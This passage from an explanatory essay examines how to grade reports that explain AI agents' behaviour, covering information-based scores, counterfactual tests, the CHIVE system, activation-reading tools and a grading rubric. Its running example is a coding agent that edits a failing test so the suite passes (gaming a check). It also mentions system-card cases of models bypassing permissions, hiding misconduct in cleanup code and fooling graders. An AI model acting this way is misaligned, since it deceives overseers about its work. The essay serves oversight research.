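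Even so, 0.36 is a modest correlation, and the correction is incomplete. On common-sense questions, the joined question and answer still scored 0.325 on RORA, a quarter of the 1.30 for good human explanations. The scores also depend on how strong the penalty is. If it is too strong, the predictor stops using useful content too, and every score falls towards zero.

### New and relevant content

Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) asked in *Explanations explained* what makes an explanation useful to a model. They expected it to be implicit content, which is information relevant to a problem but not stated in it. One model explained the correct answer to a problem about two pieces of text, and another model then tried to solve the problem with the explanation as a hint. To make the explanations less likely to give away the answer, the researchers replaced words that named it with "XXX".

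Across four sets of problems, average accuracy was 47 to 57 per cent without explanations, 50 to 64 per cent with human-written ones, and 67 to 95 per cent with ones written by a DeepSeek model. Explanations that argued against the correct answer usually lowered accuracy.

Zaninello and colleagues estimated implicit content partly with a measure called causal strength, which is based on pairs of words that tend to occur in descriptions of causes and effects. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 across the four sets. Similarity of meaning between the explanation and the problem correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.18 to 0.36. This fits the idea that explanations help by adding new, relevant content.

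The evidence is rough, though. Each set compares at most eight kinds of explanation (or none), and the researchers acknowledge that their measures do not separate what is new from what is relevant. The model writing the explanation knew the correct answer, and replacing the word "contradiction" does not hide a sentence that describes one, so some of the jump to 95 per cent may come from explanations that reveal the answer in other words. The name "causal strength" is also misleading for anyone grading a report, since the measure does not test for causation.

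*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) applied a related information score to model-written explanations and found much less benefit. Scores on five of the seven tasks were between −0.0013 and 0.0044. The exceptions were school mathematics (0.178), where working through the steps plausibly helps, and judging the sentiment of a text (−0.222). Tasks with longer explanations had higher scores, but that pattern seems to come largely from these two extremes.

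### Simulators that already know the answer

Replacing small simulators with larger language models creates another difficulty, because the larger models can predict many of a classifier's labels without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had such models predict how a classifier would label texts, for example whether it would assign a biography to a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The classifier was wrong in half the test cases, so always choosing the true label would be right half the time. Simulators that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations usually added little. Two explanation methods both averaged 0.712, although in the dentist example one method's description mentioned teeth and dentistry and the other's mentioned professors and scholarship.

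Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" stops a simulator from relying on what it already knows. But the explanations that then scored highest only named the class, which revealed what each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every test of this kind, much like the placebic control in studies of people. If it beats the real explanations, the score reflects leaked class names. They tested only fairly small simulators, without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may use explanations better.

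### Scoring reports about known behaviour

In an oversight report, the "answer" is usually the behaviour, which the reader knows from the start. A predictor already told that the agent edited the failing test can predict the edit without Report 1 or Report 2, so both reports would score about zero. The score has to measure how much a report helps predict something the reader does not yet know.

*PrimeX* (2025) measures how much people's explanations of their opinions help a model predict their other opinions. The baseline already includes the answer being explained, so restating it does not raise the score. An explanation scores only if it makes the person's answers to *other* questions more probable. The gain is often negative, which means that people's explanations of one opinion can mislead a model about their others. For an agent, the equivalent is how much an explanation improves predictions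 of the agent's behaviour in altered cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures this by comparing a simulator that has the transcript and the explanation with one that has only the transcript.

Reports on internal states need a similar baseline. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared descriptions of a model's activations with what a language model could say from the original input alone. On some tasks the activations added nothing, so a fluent description of them could have come entirely from the input.

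### New information is not always a true cause

All these scores detect information that supports an answer, but that information can be false. One common-sense question was where you would put a car near your house. Chen and colleagues took the sentence "Driveways are located in cars" from a database, and it scored 0.43 on REV, almost as high as the 0.48 for a sensible human explanation. Such sentences scored much lower on average, but the formula does not check whether they are true.

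The answer that an explanation supports can also be wrong. The language model LaMDA answered 59 per cent of a set of questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77 per cent, but LaMDA's explanations had the higher average REV score, 0.99 against 0.92. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) found a similar problem in mathematics. Cross-entropy, which uses the same log-probabilities as REV, did not consistently separate reasoning that led to right answers from reasoning that led to wrong ones. A measure of the model's uncertainty across all possible next tokens fell more reliably when the reasoning was correct.

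An explanation can add true information without identifying a cause. REV approximates conditional mutual information, which is the same in both directions. A barometer and a storm, for example, provide equal information about each other, though the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, a report that attributed the edited test to a misleading comment in the file could score well if such comments usually accompany edits, whether or not the agent ever read this one.

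A report that names the true cause can also score zero. Suppose a predictor has the full task and already expects agents to edit tests when the task demands "all tests green". Report 2 names the right sentence but doesn't change the predictions. It would score higher with a predictor that had not seen the task or did not know how agents respond to such demands. A zero can therefore mean either that the report explains nothing or that the predictor already knew the explanation. A team can separate the two by scoring the report twice on predictions about other runs, first with a bare description of the edit as the baseline and then with the full log. Report 1 should add little to either baseline, while Report 2 should add something to the bare description even if it adds nothing to the log.

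## How can a causal claim about a model's behaviour be tested?

Report 2 attributes the behaviour to the sentence about green tests, and the direct test is to delete that sentence and run the task again. To grade many explanations, researchers often use a related test in which they give a person or another model an explanation and ask them to predict what the system will do in a slightly different case. If the explanation identifies something the behaviour depends on, the predictions should improve. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such predictions its counterfactual simulatability.

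### From yes-or-no answers to written text

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure whether a model's free-text explanations let readers correctly predict its answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. GPT-4 gave a similarly misleading explanation when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there.

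Let *C*\* be the set of new questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation. Then

precision = (number of questions in *C*\* where the model gives the inferred answer) / (number of questions in *C*\*).

A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*\*, so it is higher for explanations that apply to more varied cases. A pure restatement such as "Eagles can fly because they are able to fly" settles no other question, so *C*\* is empty and neither precision nor generality can be calculated.

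GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 per cent on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the answers without the explanations, so some of the precision may come from what readers already expected.

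A model can write the same summary in many ways, so nobody can predict its exact words. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into separate points and counted how many the model followed in its next output. GPT-4 Turbo followed 81 to 89 per cent of the points in its explanations of news summaries, but only 51 to 59 per cent for medical advice. The medical figure is less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations and made mistakes in 43 per cent of the medical ones. The figure for summaries is hard to interpret because one typical point was that a summary should include the key event, which nearly all news summaries do anyway.

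*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did include a baseline. Three small models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Some explanations came from feature attribution, a method that alters parts of the input to find which ones most affect the output. The models wrote the others themselves. The table shows the percentage-point gain in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, across the three models.

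| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The attributed evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent wording added little, and the models' reasoning helped most, but much of that help was not specific to the model. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. In one published example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was about that office's founding date. That fact would help to predict any competent model's answer. The test also changes the question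 without targeting a suspected cause, so it is a weak test of causal claims.

### What models know about their own answers

A model that could identify what its answer depended on could name the smallest change to the input that would reverse that answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, the models used a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of these features, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

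When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house possible in 46 per cent of cases. That answer is correct but gives little information about what o3's prediction depends on, much like telling a team that the agent would not have edited the test if the project had had no tests.

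When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On a task about income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change 15 per cent of the time. Unstable predictions do not explain these failures, because when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91 per cent of the changes that had failed also failed under every new wording.

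Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with 18 newer models. They used 7,000 pairs of cases that mostly came from real data, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two respects. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case after seeing the answer to the first, with and without the model's explanation. If *A* is their accuracy, the normalised gain is

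(*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without).

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent gives 0.10/0.30, so the explanation removes a third of the errors. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. For ten of the models, the researchers also report that an explanation left all five predictors wrong in 6 to 15 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

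The 2026 study also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude or Gemini, that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for OpenAI's models. Models' explanations of their own answers may therefore contain some information that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

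The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible. Saying roughly which features matter is much easier than saying exactly where an answer changes, and rough knowledge is enough to improve predictions about similar cases. But the favourable result may not extend far beyond neat lists of features. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks found that two models' explanations of their own odd behaviour in ordinary conversations did not help any of five predictors.

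### CHIVE

Those conversations came from a system that Karvonen and his co-authors at Anthropic and its fellows programme released in August 2026. They call it CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It finds unexpected behaviour and looks for the cause in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
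2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the answers to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
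4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. A function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said that it returned 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, because they suggest the limits of a range. In one of several edits, it renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, and only one of 30 answers was wrong.

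| Version of the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| The names become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The names become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what the two values do | 73% |
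| The user asks Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

These results are much more informative than a single comparison. They rule out the rest of the script as the main cause and show that other names suggesting limits also produce the mistake. The user could apply this finding to functions the investigator never tested.

The investigator's written conclusions deserve less trust than its measurements. It considered whether Gemma was avoiding the subject of bugs to stay helpful, and marked this idea "refuted" because the mistake persisted when the user asked about bugs. But the mistake then occurred only half as often. The request may simply have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the idea. Karvonen and colleagues accept that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and use only the measured rates as the correct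 answers in their tests.

For those tests, they turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, counted it as false if the rate moved by at most 15, and left out everything in between. The wide gap makes sense with samples of this size. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 points even when the edit does nothing. Renaming the parameters moved the rate by 83 points, and deleting the sentence about green tests moved it by 67 in Report 3, so both claims would count as true.

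An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the models that conduct it, and using cheaper models can cut this by more than 90 per cent. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study, which was small because each answer was at most 500 tokens long. Rerunning an agent that works for hours would cost far more.

Even a visible chain of reasoning can give the wrong cause. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

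### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools for reading a model's internal states help to predict the results of such edits. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions in English about another model's activations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study.
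- A **natural language autoencoder**, the method Anthropic used in its safety testing, turns an activation into a short English description.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation down into a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. As Šekrst and Geld explain, a person or a model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, including those for two other predictors. The measure is again AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

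| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the baseline predictor, which saw only the conversation, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, for a model that reasons before it answers, and after the researchers tried to improve how the predictor used the tools. The researchers had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had reason to look for a benefit.

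The tools' outputs nearly always described both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but both were usually visible in the conversation already. The predictor needed information about the link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6 per cent. Weaker hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but adding them to the predictor's own estimate raised AUROC by only 0.001. In this respect the tools' outputs resembled a restatement, because they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read.

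The tools changed the predictor's answer on 8 to 16 per cent of claims, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One of the losses shows how an accurate-sounding description can mislead. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name was the default value for another tool listed in the prompt, and Gemma stopped using it when the investigator changed that default. The predictor concluded instead that Gemma had thought of a well-known name, because the descriptions from the predictor's tool mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Before consulting the tool, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right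 answer.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions natural language autoencoders produce can include verifiably false statements about the text a model has read, and that further training does not make these statements less frequent.

### What a model "viewed" or "knew"

Developers use these tools in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In their post about CHIVE, Karvonen and his co-authors give two examples from recent cards. In one, a model "viewed" getting round its permissions as legitimate, and in the other, a model "knew" that its cleanup code was hiding something it should not have done. Such sentences describe what the model represented internally but do not state a cause.

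Yet readers will usually infer a causal claim. The sentence saying that a model viewed a bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stayed within its permissions had it viewed the bypass as forbidden. The other sentence is worrying largely because it suggests that the model wrote the cleanup code to hide something, but the model might have tidied up after any task. The reading alone can't settle either question. Developers also often take readings after the model has acted, when a representation of deception may describe the past act rather than an intention.

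Developers could in principle test both suggestions by telling the model explicitly that the bypass is forbidden, and by giving it a task where cleaning up would hide nothing, then seeing whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents shows why such checks matter. Making Claude Mythos 5 more aware that the internet might be real did not make it act outside the test any less often, though a sentence about what the model believed would have led readers to expect that it would.

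Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now. They also recommend that system cards distinguish what only the tool revealed from what a reader could learn from the transcript. Most case studies in system cards don't make this distinction, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

A common defence of the tools is that they are good at suggesting hypotheses for others to test. Karvonen and his co-authors revisited four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. However, the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the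 descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. A tool could still save time by showing which obvious hypothesis to test first.

### The case for the tools

There are good reasons not to dismiss the tools. The behaviours that CHIVE finds are mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Karvonen and his co-authors also allowed the predictors only to read activations, not to alter anything, because altering the prompt would have run the experiment they were supposed to predict. This excluded methods that change a model's internal states to see the effect, which are better suited to finding causes. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

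All three tools had also clearly improved auditors' results in earlier tests called auditing games. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not reveal, and an auditor tries to find out what the quirk is. Karvonen and his co-authors suggest that a trained-in quirk stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often a detail of the prompt, and a tool that lists this detail among hundreds of others does not show that it matters. If this explanation is right, the tools may be most useful for finding information that is not in the prompt.

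*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended natural language autoencoders to combine activations from several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims. The new versions did better on several auditing tasks, including identifying whether a hint had misled a model, which is a causal question much like CHIVE's. But training an autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some of the tasks.

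### How a counterfactual test can go wrong

Editing the prompt gives better evidence than reading activations, but the edit has to isolate the suspected cause. Deleting the sentence about green tests also makes the task shorter and removes its only condition for finishing. A fairer comparison would replace the sentence with another condition, such as "finish when you have explained the fault". Editing a planted hint can cause a similar problem. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers switched a hint from one answer to another, which also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer the model was explaining. In CHIVE, a judge model found that about 10 per cent of the edits had changed several things at once, and the researchers excluded them from their main results.

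Some behaviour changes for no apparent reason. A model may name a story's main character Sarah with one prompt and Anna after a trivial rewording, and an investigator could easily mistake the rewording for a meaningful cause. Even an identical prompt can produce different answers, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging an explanation by a single run. Karvonen and his co-authors had another agent redo each edit in its own words, and kept only the claims for which the new edit gave the same result, about 90 per cent of them.

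Causal claims about rare behaviour are harder to test. CHIVE excludes anything that happens in fewer than 30 per cent of answers, but many incidents that matter for oversight are much less common. If an agent does something harmful in 1 per cent of runs, a set of 30 runs will contain no example about three times out of four. A team could delete an irrelevant sentence, see no harm in the next 30 runs, and wrongly conclude that it had found the cause.

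Overdetermination can hide a real cause. Suppose the project's guidelines also require all tests to pass, and either the guidelines or the sentence about green tests is enough on its own to produce edits in 24 of 30 runs. Deleting the sentence would leave the rate at 24 of 30, and CHIVE's rule would correctly mark as false the claim that deleting it changes the behaviour. But the team would be wrong to conclude that the sentence is harmless, because it would produce just as many edits in a project without those guidelines. To discover this, the team would have to remove both instructions and then restore them one at a time.

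A related problem arises when one cause prevents another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, and so never checks her credit, which is also bad. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and refused her anyway, so changing her gender alone seems to make no difference. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's solution is to make the change while holding some other fact at its actual value, in this case that Alice did not fail a credit check. A male applicant then gets the loan, which shows that her gender caused the refusal.

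When causes work only in combination, changing one at a time makes each look responsible for nearly the whole effect. Changing "max" alone reduced Gemma's mistake rate by 70 percentage points, and changing "min" alone reduced it by 80. Those reductions add up to 150 points, but the original rate was only 87 per cent. The effect can't be divided between the two names because the mistake mostly needs both.

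Finally, no prompt edit can remove what a model learned in training. A user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator", and in 29 of 30 answers the model described the peace-seeking Wilson of real history. When the investigator gave the character a fictional name, this happened in only three. The edit shows that the name triggers the behaviour, but it does so only because of what the model had learned about Wilson. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that a bias from training can also be weaker than a planted hint, spread across more of the model and unconnected to any particular words.

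If the coding agent learned in training to edit tests, every prompt the team tries might produce some edits. That would not prove that training was responsible, since the team might have missed the relevant part of the prompt. The direct test is to retrain the model on altered data, which is expensive and usually possible only for its developer. Other teams can give the same task to models with different training, but those models will differ in many other ways.

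## How should a report be graded for explanatory content?

A grader usually cannot rerun the agent for every sentence in an oversight report, but can check what evidence each sentence has and what kind of claim that evidence supports. Several proposals published in 2026 each cover part of a grading procedure for oversight reports, and together they cover most of one.

### What a claim to explain has to show

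Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements that people tend to credit together. A model that correctly predicts what people choose has captured a pattern in their choices, and one that writes plausible reasons for those choices has produced rationales. A model has explained a choice only if there is good evidence that its account tracks what produced or shaped the choice. Wang also gives credit for proposing a mechanism worth testing, but does not count this as explanation.

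For the credit of explanation, Wang sets four requirements:

1. Name the target, such as a preference, a rule the person followed or a feature of the situation.
2. Show that the evidence separates the account from weaker rivals, such as a narrator who learns the choice first and then writes a reason for it.
3. Use a test that suits the target.
4. State which tasks and people the result covers.

In Wang's worked example, a model predicts which gambles people take and writes that they dislike losses. General caution about risk might fit the same choices. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could change the point from which people count gains and losses, or use pairs of gambles for which the explanations predict different choices. If the model's explanation passed such a test, it would explain choices in that task, but not human decisions in general.

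Wang is writing about human decisions, but the four requirements apply to AI systems with little change. The third is often easier to meet, because a team can rerun the same agent with one change, whereas a person remembers the first attempt. The weaker rivals are also easy to identify. A narrator who knew only that the agent had edited the failing test could write Report 1, which cites the agent's priority. A narrator who had also read the task could write Report 2, which blames the sentence about green tests. Neither could get the counts in Report 3 without running the agent, but either could invent them, so a grader needs to see the sixty logs.

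Wang also warns that a model's written reasoning can be faithful to the model's computation and still be wrong about the person. Oversight reports have the same problem when one model writes about another. The reasoning may show exactly how the writer reached its diagnosis, but it is not evidence about the agent.

### Whether the evidence fits the claim

Many reports build on automatic labels such as "the agent verified its result". *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested such labels by giving eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value 15 per cent of the time. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model carried on with 6 without comment. The labelling program looked only for repeated calculations, so it recorded no check in this run but did record one when a model was stuck in a loop. Its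 labels agreed only modestly with a human reviewer's (a kappa of 0.29), and two people who labelled runs without seeing the automatic labels agreed with each other no better.

Adeniji and colleagues propose recording each label with its supporting evidence, any known risks, and notes on whether its question applied to the event and whether something cut the run short. Human corrections should appear beside the original label, not replace it. A writer who explains a success by saying that the agent checked its work would then have to provide evidence of the check.

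Evidence can also be genuine but belong to something else. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), a small language model wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and other governance documents. Besides the passage, it received extracts from the text, readings of another model's internal states, or both. In a control condition, it received readings from a different passage without being told. Reviewers scored 240 reports from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better in every column except the last.

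| Evidence given to the writer | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Extracts and readings | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Readings from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 reports with swapped readings, 39 still scored 4 for correctness, although all 60 got the worst score for misuse. The writer could reach a sound conclusion from the passage itself and then cite irrelevant readings in support. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The writer cited about ten pieces of evidence per report whether or not the readings belonged to the passage, so a grader should not treat the number of citations as a sign of quality.

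The misuse scores partly follow from the set-up, since a writer with no internal readings could not misuse them. One small model wrote all the reports. On a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers agreed closely about misuse (weighted kappa 0.88) but poorly about correctness (0.25). This suggests that graders do better with a specific question about evidence than with a general one about quality.

A team could adapt this control to diagnoses, though nobody appears to have done so. The team would give the writer log extracts from a different run and see whether the stated cause changed. If it stayed the same, the diagnosis was probably not based on the original extracts. Report 1 would stay the same after any swap, because it could be written from the edit alone. If the cause changed, that would show that the writer had used the extracts, but not that the diagnosis was right.

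### From a source to a cause

To check a claim against a long log, a grader first has to find the relevant place. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a specific question about an action and returns the source, the step where the relevant information or rule first came into play, along with the later steps that carried it to the action. If an airline's agent cancels a reservation, for example, asking which policy governed the cancellation leads to a rule about passenger numbers, while asking where the reservation number came from leads to the customer's request.

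The system uses small models that took no part in the run. It measures how strongly each part of the log affects their preference for the actual action over an alternative, and gives more weight to parts that resemble the question. It found the right source for 64.5 per cent of 1,041 questions, compared with 60.4 per cent for the best large model asked directly. Its accuracy ranged from 95 per cent for questions about unsafe behaviour to 37 per cent for questions about where a value came from. In one error on the latter type of question, the system chose the step where the agent reused a postcode instead of the earlier step where it had looked the postcode up.

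Even a correctly identified source may not have caused the agent's action. Liu and colleagues write that their traces "do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model". Some of the small models that were worse at reproducing an agent's actions were better at finding the sources of those actions, so the method seems to follow information through the text regardless of what caused the agent to act. Reviewers also questioned 17.6 per cent of the benchmark's 1,396 reference sources, in each case because another source was plausible. In the coding example, the agent edited the test in 24 of the runs where it had the sentence about green tests. A question about the finishing condition would lead to that sentence in all 24 runs, but about four of the edits would probably have happened without it.

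Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore propose a stricter norm. Anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should restore the state from that point in the run, change only the suspected factor in what the agent sees, and let the same agent continue, or else use an estimation method that others have validated against such tests. They also want a measurement of how well the restored state matches the original. In their check of 24 saved states, five copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools rarely failed at random and in 20 when tools failed more often. The copies lacked the original's position in a sequence of random numbers. Agreement between copies therefore does not show that they match the original.

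A rerun also needs a control, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked 13 models to repair failed office tasks by replacing one action. Each repair's score was the agent's success rate after the new action minus its success rate after replaying its own action at the same step. In one task, nine models rewrote the agent's final email. The agent succeeded in one of five attempts with its original email and in all five with seven of the new ones, which therefore scored +80 points. With the other two, it succeeded in four of five. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, but it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund, so that diagnosis scored −60.

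Across the 62 failures in the benchmark, replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. Without this control, a diagnosis would get credit for those recoveries. Canale and Soulis add that a repair can work without identifying the earliest cause, so even a diagnosis with a high score may not explain why the run failed.

### Six questions in order

The table turns these proposals into six questions. Steps marked "New" combine or extend the sources, and the order of the questions is also new.

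| Question | A good answer contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What contrast does the report explain? | The behaviour and the alternative to it | Wang's target; new: stating it as a contrast, after van Fraassen |
| 2. Is the cause distinct from the behaviour? | A factor that could vary while the behaviour stayed fixed, and the reverse | Woodward's independent fixability; new: using it to grade reports |
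| 3. What would change if someone altered the cause? | A specific change and the expected result | Woodward's account of explanation; Wang's fitting test |
| 4. Did anyone try it? | Reruns with a control, and their number | Pakhomov and Nijkamp; Canale and Soulis |
| 5. What does the report add to the transcript? | Something that a reader of the log could not already tell | The transcript-only baseline used with CHIVE; new: swapping the evidence behind a diagnosis |
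| 6. Which statements are untested? | A label on each one, and the scope of the tested ones | Adeniji and colleagues; Wang |

Adding up points for the six answers would be a mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a response graded on a weighted checklist can miss a critical item and recover the lost points on easier ones. Similarly, a report could earn points for stating its contrast clearly and labelling every untested sentence, but still offer no cause.

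Questions 2 to 4 should therefore set the grade. A report that fails question 2 is a description, however well written. One that passes questions 2 and 3 offers a hypothesis, and one that also passes question 4 contains a tested cause. The answers to the other three questions show what the grade covers. For non-causal explanations, a grader can replace question 2 by asking whether the account contains anything beyond the behaviour.

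### The three reports graded

| Question | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contrast | Only a hint: editing rather than repairing | None, though the sentence is a reason not to leave the test failing | Editing against everything else the agent did |
| 2. Distinct cause | No: the edit is the only sign of the priority | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Effect of a change | None that differs from the edit itself | Implied: fewer edits without the sentence | A fall from 24 edits in 30 runs to 4 in 30 |
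| 4. Trial | No | No | Yes, with 60 runs |
| 5. Addition to the transcript | Nothing | No new fact, but it picks one line out of the log | The results of the other runs |
| 6. Untested statements | The priority, without a label | The whole causal claim, without a label | The cause of this one edit, and any wider claim, without labels |
| **Grade** | Description | Hypothesis | Tested cause |

Report 3 gets the highest grade but still has faults. It explains a single edit, while its numbers compare rates. Let *p*₁ be the rate of edits with the sentence and *p*₀ the rate without it. If the measured rates are exact, the share of edits made with the sentence that would not have happened without it is at least

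(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (24 − 4) / 24 ≈ 0.83.

So the sentence probably caused this edit, but that isn't certain. The comparison also lacked a neutral finishing condition in place of the sentence, similar to the equal-length placebo text that Pakhomov and Nijkamp list among their ways of altering an agent's history. The report should also state that the result covers one agent and one task.

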